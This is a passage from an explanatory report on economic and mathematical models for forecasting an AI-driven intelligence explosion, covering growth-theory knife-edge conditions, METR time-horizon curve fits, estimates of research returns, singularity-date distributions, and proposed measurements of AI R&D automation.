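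Earlier studies disagree even about whether β is positive. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists their results, many of which measure ideas by counting patents. The exponent on research effort ranges from 0.1 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing ideas from 0.02 to 1.44. In the notation used here, β is therefore between −0.44 and 0.98. A negative β means that each discovery makes the next one easier, so even a fixed number of researchers would produce accelerating progress. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 from productivity data, assuming a λ of 1.

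### The knife-edge problem

Steady growth also makes an awkward demand on the equations. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows at a constant rate only if φ, which is 1 − β, is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. Starting from growth of 2 percent a year, small departures have the following effects:

| φ | Growth after 100 years | After 400 years | After 500 years |
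|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 2.5% | 10% | infinite |

No measurement could establish that an exponent is exactly 1, and a century of noisy data is barely enough to distinguish 2 percent growth from 2.5 percent. At ordinary growth rates, a small error in the exponent takes centuries to matter. But if A doubles every 4.5 months, as AI software does in Chan and colleagues' example, A becomes infinite in about five and a half years when φ is 1.1.

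Semi-endogenous theory works with any positive β, so it does not need an exact value of φ. But it does need the research workforce to grow exponentially, which requires population growth to be exactly proportional to population. Jakub Growiec showed in 2007 that every model that produces exponential growth contains an exact condition somewhere. *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec, 2010) extended the result to other regular paths, such as logistic curves. In each case, a tiny change to some parameter can overturn the model's long-run predictions.

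Several economists have tried to explain steady growth without relying on an exact condition. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argued that innovation-based growth theory is more general than it appears. Pietro Peretto went further in *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2018), with a model in which firms improve their products while new firms keep entering the market. Peretto argues that entry stabilises the incentive to do research, allowing steady growth across a range of parameter values. Growiec's theorem implies that an exact condition must remain somewhere. In product-based theories, one candidate is the requirement that the number of products grow exactly as fast as the population. If it grew only nine tenths as fast, the economy's growth rate would drift upwards.

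Standard models have growth staying at 2 percent, but Growiec's result makes this a weaker reason to expect that it will. The result doesn't favour an explosion either, because a hyperbola is also a regular path and requires ε to stay constant while technology improves a hundredfold or more.

### Growth regressions and "mathiness"

Growth rates vary much more between countries than they have between decades in the United States. In the 1990s many economists therefore ran regressions across countries, relating growth to schooling, trade, investment and dozens of other variables. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (1992), Ross Levine and David Renelt tested whether the findings held when they changed which other variables each regression included. Almost none did, apart from a link between growth and investment.

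In *Growth Empirics and Reality* (2001), William Brock and Steven Durlauf explained that growth theories are open-ended, meaning that one can be true without another being false. Trade may raise growth whether or not schooling does, so no theory tells the researcher which variables to leave out, and there are about as many candidate variables as countries. Results also depend on how a variable enters the model. In *The role of human capital in economic development* (1994), Benhabib and Spiegel found that education had no significant effect on growth when they treated it as an ordinary input to production, but a positive effect when they let it influence the growth of TFP, as Romer's theory suggests.

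In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Romer accused some colleagues of using mathematics that looks rigorous but connects only loosely to words and measurements. Solow's K stood for machines and buildings that a statistician could count, but a 2010 model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott used an input called "location", which Romer criticised for having no unit of measurement and corresponding to nothing observable. Romer thought such looseness let economists present an assumption they favoured as a finding. Takeoff models run a similar risk when modellers estimate A from software efficiency and readers take it to mean intelligence.

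### Benjamin Jones's review

Davidson and the economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, disagreed over whether this theory supports explosive growth. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones replied that the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If it was 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The record reliably shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

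Davidson accepted much of this, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent. His reply shows that a lack of precedent does not make explosive growth impossible, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

Jones also doubted that societies could change fast enough to sustain growth of 30 percent a year. Income would grow about 700-fold in 25 years, and pilots, doctors and their political allies would resist replacing airports, equipment and skills that quickly. Davidson answered that some growth needs little new infrastructure. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and raising everyone to the $1 million that some people already spend would take 18 years of 30 percent growth. This example is optimistic, since rich people spend much of their money on houses, land and other people's time. Jones objected that poor countries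 lag behind because of problems like corruption and conflict, and saw no explanation of how AI would solve them. Davidson thought political resistance would delay explosive growth but not prevent it, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the rest.

Their main disagreement was about bottlenecks. Computing has improved by more than 30 percent a year for decades, Jones noted, while American productivity growth seems to have slowed. As a product gets cheaper, it makes up less of the economy, and the tasks that have not improved make up more. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson made it fourfold. The usual formula for two equal groups of tasks, with productivities a and b, is

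Y = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative and a becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and output rises by a factor of (½)^(1/ρ). Davidson used a ρ of −½, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds and gives a factor of 4. Jones named no value, but a 50 percent rise in this formula requires an elasticity of about 0.37. At 30 percent annual growth, output would take about five years to rise fourfold and a year and a half to rise 50 percent. In either case, automating half of all tasks would speed up growth only temporarily, unless AI went on to automate the other half.

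Jones doubted that even full automation would be enough. More self-driving cars would not make a journey faster, so better transport would need new inventions, which need experiments that take time. By the end, their views were closer. Jones found a decade of 30 percent growth more plausible than a century of it, and Davidson agreed that the longer such growth had to last, the less likely it was.

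### An economy that nobody has observed

Neither economist could cite a case that would settle the argument, because capital has never replaced nearly all labour in any economy. Besiroglu puts labour's share of world output at 65 to 70 percent. In the economies that Charles Jones and Bloom and colleagues studied, people did the research, population limited the number of researchers, and output grew by a few percent a year. A forecaster who applies the same equations to an automated economy raises capital's exponent from about one third to 1 and replaces researchers with machines, but still takes the other parameters from an economy in which people did the work.

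The mechanization of farming is the closest historical test of how full automation would affect growth. In rich countries, machines took over most farm work, and agriculture shrank from about half of output to a couple of percent. The displaced workers found jobs in other sectors. In a fully automated economy, no other sector would need them, so the history of farming cannot show whether growth would stay near 3 percent or reach 30 percent.

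## The choice of equation

A forecaster has to choose an equation before estimating its parameters, and most takeoff models use a power law. The level of technology, A, then grows at the rate cA^(1+ε), and any positive ε makes it reach infinity in finite time. Ord shows that much of this result comes from choosing a power law. Some other equations describe a feedback loop just as well but produce growth that accelerates forever without reaching a singularity.

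### Acceleration without a singularity

Ord starts from a more general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

The function f can be any rule that gives the speed of progress at the current level of technology, A. The growth rate is f(A)/A. Growth is super-exponential if this rate rises without limit as A increases and f(A) stays above zero, so that A never levels off.

A singularity requires more than that. Time equals distance divided by speed, so a small improvement dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time from today's level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

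T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at time T, which is 1/(εg) for the power law. Otherwise A never reaches infinity, however much its growth accelerates.

Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is then log A, which has no upper limit, so growth is super-exponential. But A never reaches infinity in finite time, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also has no upper limit. It rises slowly, reaching only about 7.7 when A has a thousand digits. Meanwhile, log A grows exponentially. If log A doubled every year, A would go from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million in three years.

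When growth accelerates under a power law, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by the same percentage. However small that percentage is, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so A reaches a singularity. Under A log A, every doubling of A adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking and growth can accelerate forever without a singularity. A forecaster who uses a power law has therefore assumed that any lasting acceleration leads to a singularity.

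A log A could plausibly arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Still, few equations fall between exponential growth and a singularity. Squaring the logarithm, to give A(log A)², restores the singularity, and a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could end the acceleration.

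Measurements cannot settle which side of the line a real process is on, because the integral covers every level of A up to infinity and researchers can observe only a limited range. Ord therefore treats measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, but not as proof.

### The time for one round of improvement

All these equations assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company must first train a new model, test it and deploy it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. It could be seconds when an AI system rewrites the software tools around a model, months when it improves the main stage of training, and decades when it designs a new kind of chip-making machine.

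If every round takes equally long, progress follows a step-by-step equation:

A after the round = A before it + f(A before it)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity in the time one round takes. In the step-by-step version, A is only 2 after the first round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the next four. Progress is still extremely fast, but whatever f is, A is finite at every date, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

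A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite. A then only has to grow without bound, and adding 1 in each round is enough.

Doubling times can mislead here because they can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. In the A² example, the fifth round contains almost 11 doublings. Someone who saw only the shrinking doubling times might predict a singularity that cannot happen.

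Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they should soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops advance too. AI could shorten its own training, but probably only down to some minimum. If each generation improved A by a fixed percentage, progress would accelerate while generations got shorter, become a very fast exponential once they reached the minimum length, and finally level off.

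Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a paper mainly about how chance affects the singularity date, prove a matching result for the idea production function. They assume that new software joins the research workforce only after a fixed delay D:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) [k A(t−D)]^λ

Here k is the amount of research labour per unit of A. Any delay above zero removes the singularity, however large r is. During any period of length D, the size of the workforce depends only on software that existed when the period began, so the workforce and the progress it makes are both finite. The same argument applies to every later period. The proof requires the whole workforce to wait for deployment, so it does not cover a system in which some improvements speed up research immediately. It also requires the delay to be fixed, but AI might shorten it.

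The table compares the three equations using Chan and colleagues' exponents. In each, the efficiency of AI software initially doubles every 4.5 months. The constants in the A log A column also make its initial acceleration match the power law's. The delayed column assumes that software was improving at the starting rate before the start.

| Months from the start | Power law | A log A | Power law with a 3-month delay |
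|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 10.5 times | 8.3 times | 7 times |
| 15 | 380 times | 42 times | 28 times |
| 17 | infinite | 95 times | 55 times |
| 24 | – | 3,900 times | 1,300 times |

After five months the three forecasts differ by about 5 percent, too little to detect in real data. After 15 months the highest is more than 13 times the lowest. Even in the slowest forecast, software improves more than a thousandfold within two years, so a takeoff does not require a singularity. Li and colleagues calculate that with a three-month delay, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which would turn a thousandfold improvement into a millionfold one over each such period. Ord similarly points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, with no acceleration after it begins.

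### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

The same problem arises with real data in a recent dispute over AI capabilities. The measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models and reported that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

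*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The paper, published in February 2026, puts the curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, at 6 June 2025.

They also built a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, meaning the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. This lets a new technology keep overall progress roughly exponential while an older one levels off. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. In this model, exponential progress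 could continue only if there were a further breakthrough.

The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this is weak evidence for the S-curve. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve's parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in hours also depend mostly on the few most capable models. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and all the curves were judged on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and want to show that forecasts of it are fragile. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same aim but a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

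In May 2026 the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* put this forecast first in a list of S-curves predicted too early. The essay doesn't name the paper, but it describes an analysis of METR's graph by a Wharton team in early 2026, which matches Ge and colleagues. It reports that the next model released didn't fit their curve. The list also includes repeated forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off. All of these examples underestimated growth, whereas von Foerster's population curve overestimated it.

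Later measurements count heavily against the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection with a horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling should be no more than about six hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a horizon below the ceiling was still possible. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's May estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, is entirely above the ceiling and leaves much less room for doubt. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by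 November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

The original exponential also turned out too low. If horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached about 13 hours by November 2026. The two-part model had flattened below that exponential by then, so its forecast was even further off.

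The latest estimates are less precise than these figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its horizon. The resulting interval was so wide that Lee thought in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

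Time horizons also cover only part of what AI would need for a takeoff. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Ord adds that AI could reach an infinite time horizon without infinite intelligence, just by never failing at the kind of task tested. A singularity in a curve fitted to time horizons would therefore not imply one in research or the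 economy.

### Why early data fit several curves

METR says it did not fit an S-curve because the early part of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. A quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10 percent below the exponential it started on. At the inflection point it is below by a factor of two, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13. A slowdown could therefore be well under way before anyone could detect it from a handful of models.

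A better test is to fit each curve to the earlier data and check its predictions against the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of AI capability. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. Three measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described them best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems with few attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

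These results support the claim that progress on checkable tasks sped up around 2024, but they don't show whether it will keep speeding up. A single jump to a faster pace and a continuous acceleration can look alike over two years, as they did in the world output data, but they imply very different futures.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that anyone who does not understand the process behind a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. The AI trend began around 2019, so the median forecast is seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two. This rule does not require choosing a curve, but it does require choosing a starting date, which depends on what counts as the trend. If the trend began in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the same formula gives about a 55 percent chance that it ends within two years.

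Knowing how the process works is more useful, as the essay also argues. An epidemiologist can predict when an epidemic will slow from how fast the disease spreads and how many people remain to be infected, even while cases are still rising exponentially. For AI, the generation time is one useful fact about the process. Ord proposes that governments require leading AI companies to report how long their main training stages take. If those times stopped falling while capabilities kept accelerating, that would be evidence against an approaching singularity, even if a hyperbola still fitted the capability data.

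## Uncertain parameters and what they do to the forecast date

Even if the power law is the right equation for automated AI research, its forecast depends on λ, β and the starting growth rate, and nobody knows these numbers well. Chan and colleagues' central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, make r about 1.39 and lead to the 17-month forecast. One of their 90 percent intervals for r runs from 0.727 to 2.094. An r at the top of that interval leads to a singularity after six months, while an r at the bottom leads to no singularity at all.

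### Where the estimates come from

The exponents and the interval come from Ho and Whitfill's (2025) essay for Epoch AI, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They compared research effort with software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If models in 2025 need a third of the compute that equally good models needed in 2024, software quality has tripled. They measured research effort by counting published papers, although Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors.

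For each field, Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate of progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it as far as the data allow. The data did not allow much:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
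| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |

Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates confirms that the interval of 0.727 to 2.094 is for computer vision. The interval for language models, which companies now use to automate their research, lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculated the r of 1.39 by averaging λ and β separately across all three fields, so it does not describe any single field. Tadepalli also lists an earlier computer vision estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and a computer chess estimate of 0.83 by Erdil and colleagues.

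Counting papers can bias r in either direction. Language models rely on "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the vision research. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some apparent software progress may depend on bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance a lot when training compute is high and only a little when it is low. If progress depends on compute in this way, r would be lower with hardware fixed than the record suggests. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training stage, and including them would raise r.

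Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold), while software efficiency in the field grew at about 1.1 (threefold). Compute makes up about two thirds of the research budget, so total effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. Counting only staff would give 1.29, so the definition of research effort can move r across the threshold. Neither figure includes academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher than both.

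A λ of 1.40 also exceeds the usual cap of 1, and Ho and Whitfill call such an exponent unrealistic in a footnote. They attribute it to the data, which are insufficient to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 reduces β to 0.72 and moves the singularity from 17 months to 23. With a λ of 0.5, it moves to 47 months.

### From r to a date

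If ε is written as β(r − 1), the singularity formula T = 1/(εg) becomes T = 1/(β(r − 1)g). With β at 1.01 and efficiency initially doubling every 4.5 months, the time to the singularity, T, is about 6.4 months divided by r − 1.

| r | Singularity after | Efficiency after 5 months | Efficiency after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.094 | 6 months | 5.6 times | – |
| 1.386 | 17 months | 2.5 times | 26 times |
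| 1.1 | 64 months | 2.2 times | 7.7 times |
| 1 | never | 2.2 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.727 | never | 2.0 times | 4.5 times |

The forecast date is more sensitive to decreases in r than to increases. Raising r from 1.386 to 2.094 brings the date forward by 11 months, while lowering it to 1.1, a change less than half as large, delays the date by almost four years. At 1.01, the wait is more than half a century. Efficiency still improves when r is below 1. At 0.727, it improves 13-fold in two years, while its doubling time lengthens from 4.5 months to 9.

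The starting rate matters just as much, since halving it doubles every wait in the table. The 4.5-month figure describes how fast the compute needed for training falls. Tadepalli focuses more on the compute needed to run a trained model, and combines four estimates into a central rate of 0.92 a year, or a doubling time of 9 months. Using that rate, with nothing else changed, would move the central forecast from 17 months to 33.

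Chan and colleagues also assume that progress is still at today's pace when AI takes over research, although the workforce would by then be far larger. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models use about 500,000 on a day's worth of research work. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. If the workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold and λ were 1.40, the equation would make progress almost 16,000 times faster and bring the singularity within an hour. Ho and Whitfill reject results of this kind because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Starting from today's pace avoids such results, but it is the forecasters' assumption and doesn't follow from the equation.

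### Why the average wait is infinite

The table doesn't show how likely each value of r is. Li and colleagues assigned probabilities to these values using a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that matches the interval of 0.727 to 2.094. They kept β at 1.01 and the initial doubling time at 4.5 months. The chance that r exceeds 1 is then 74 percent. If it does, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months and the mean is infinite, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten.

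The mean is infinite, even though every explosion in the calculation happens at a finite date, because r can lie just above 1, where waits become extremely long. Halving the distance between r and 1 doubles the wait and roughly halves the probability of being that close, so a wait of more than 20 years is about half as likely as one of more than 10. Waits of 10 to 20 years have a probability of about 3.6 percent and add about six months to the mean. Waits of 20 to 40 years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add another six months. Waits of 40 to 80 years add the same amount, as does each further doubling, so the total has no limit.

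The mean is therefore useless as a summary. If a forecaster simulated this model and averaged the dates, the average would keep drifting upwards as they added runs. The median is stable, but the 17-month figure excludes the 26 percent of cases in which no singularity occurs. When those cases are included, the chance of a singularity reaches one half only after about 27 months.

Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, since their calculation cannot show that the interval is right. The result depends heavily on which field the interval comes from. The same method gives a 97 percent chance that r exceeds 1 with the interval for language models, but roughly 50 percent with the interval for reinforcement learning.

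Even if we knew r exactly, we could not predict the exact date, because discoveries arrive irregularly. In Li and colleagues' model, each new idea multiplies the quality of AI software by a fixed factor and arrives after a random wait, which gets shorter on average as the software improves. The range of likely dates depends on the size of that factor, and nobody knows which size is realistic. With r at 1.386 and ideas that each add 1 percent, the random waits average out, and the singularity comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. The range widens to 10 to 32 months if each idea doubles the quality, and to 7 to 57 months if each multiplies it by ten.

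### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli puts the uncertainty into the model that separates efficiency, the amount of research that a given stock of computers can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. Each margin has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1:

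efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R)

In both, g_R is the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year, and g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year. Dividing g_ν by g_R gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a complete record of which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. METR's time horizons have grown at a rate g_h of 1.93 a year since 2023. The share of that growth that came from better software, s, is about 46 percent, and the rest came from more training compute. The parameter k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At the central value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is set at 0.61.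 The lower σ is, the more the remaining human tasks hold back research as a whole, and the faster their share must shrink. These inputs give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
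| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Efficiency passes its test in 56 percent of the runs and capability passes its own in 85 percent, so either figure alone overstates the chance of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs, which is a more robust finding.

Efficiency progress is also the main source of uncertainty. Learning its exact rate would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, whereas learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. (The shares do not add up to 100 because some variance comes from combinations of inputs.) An explosion occurs in 85 percent of the runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

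The four estimates behind the central rate show how weak the evidence is. The fall in the price of running AI models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, suggests efficiency growth of 1.17 a year. Studies of training compute suggest 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for image recognition. Another study, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, suggests 0.09. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first estimate and a sixth to each of the others. That choice is defensible, but so are the two alternatives that follow. Equal weights would give a rate of 0.79 and efficiency returns of 0.92, just below the threshold. Using only the first estimate would give returns of 1.36.

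Explosions occur in 49 percent of runs when the inputs come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The inputs are rough because the central value of k rests on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the data on staff and on running costs cover different periods.

The simulation also varies only the parameter values, and every run uses the same equations. In these equations, for example, each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, however long the tasks become, and automation never reaches 100 percent. The equations leave out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion. They also leave out AI that judges research directions far better than any person, which could cause one by another route.

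### Detecting an explosion in progress

Observers might narrow the range by watching the acceleration begin. Li and colleagues calculated how long that would take under conditions that favour the observer. The observer sees every new idea arrive, knows the initial rate of arrival, and must decide whether progress is steadily exponential or accelerating by a known amount. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of ideas, with at most a 5 percent chance of error whichever is true.

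Suppose each idea raises the arrival rate of the next by a small fraction ℓ. After k ideas the two possibilities differ by about kℓ, and the evidence in each waiting time grows with the square of that difference. Over n ideas, the evidence adds up to an amount proportional to ℓ²n³. It has to reach a fixed level, so for small ℓ the number of ideas needed is

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

This is the cube-root law. If each idea speeds up progress by an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many ideas. Li and colleagues also calculated exact figures for r = 1.386 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months:

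| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time of detection | Average time left | 90 percent range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days | 2–19 days |

Progress gives useful warning if it comes in many small steps, but almost none if it comes in rare breakthroughs, because then only a few events separate the start from the singularity. If each idea doubles the quality of the software, the warning comes when progress is already about ten times faster than at the start.

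Weaker explosions take longer to detect but leave more time afterward. With r at 1.1 and ideas of 1 percent, the formula gives detection after about 320 ideas, at about 18 months, with almost four years to go. The most dangerous case for an observer is therefore a high r with large, irregular breakthroughs.

Real observers would do worse than the table suggests. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that observers who also had to estimate the initial rate of arrival would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. For ideas of 1 percent, that would cut the time left from 10 months to about 7.5. Ideas are also hard to count. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Many of the manuscripts were variations on related results, so the number of manuscripts is not the number of new ideas.

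As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty about the time left shrinks only in proportion to that time. When each idea doubles the quality of the software, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the doubling time rather than to a calendar date. For a safeguard that takes 12 months to set up to have a 95 percent chance of being ready before the singularity, work must begin while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so preparations would have to begin before AI took over the research.

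### Measurements that could narrow the range

Researchers can measure the feedback loop before any explosion, since AI already does part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its present strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work imply about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Engineers can misjudge their own speed, and Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, but repeating it with better data would show whether the gap was closing.

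AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first is the largest source of Tadepalli's uncertainty. The spending figures would help settle whether OpenAI's record implies an r of 0.96 or 1.29.

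Companies already publish some figures, but rarely the ones needed for the models. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that such a figure measures activity, not the effective amount of research or r. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. These ratings could replace Tadepalli's indirect estimate of capability, which relies on the 15 long tasks, but Anthropic published only the totals.

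*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measurements, including researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, how companies distribute their compute, and capital's share of research spending, which should rise as machines replace staff. Existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and reveal little about choosing research ideas, so the paper also suggests randomised trials that compare human and AI researchers. No measure is reliable alone. For example, headcount could fall because of automation or a funding shortage, and data on how researchers spend their time would help distinguish the two. Since companies may regard much of this information as commercially sensitive, the paper suggests confidential reports to governments, possibly published as industry totals. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues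 want policymakers to consider making standardised reports compulsory.

Even with better records, λ and β could not be estimated separately as long as research effort and software quality rise smoothly together. Experiments could separate them by deliberately changing one input. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also propose testing whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. If small experiments predict large-scale results well, a fixed stock of computers would limit automated research less.

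In these experiments, showing that an improvement works at the frontier takes a training run of frontier size, which only a few companies can afford. The experiments would measure those companies' own progress, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep the results to themselves.

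## Bottlenecks and other constraints that models include or omit

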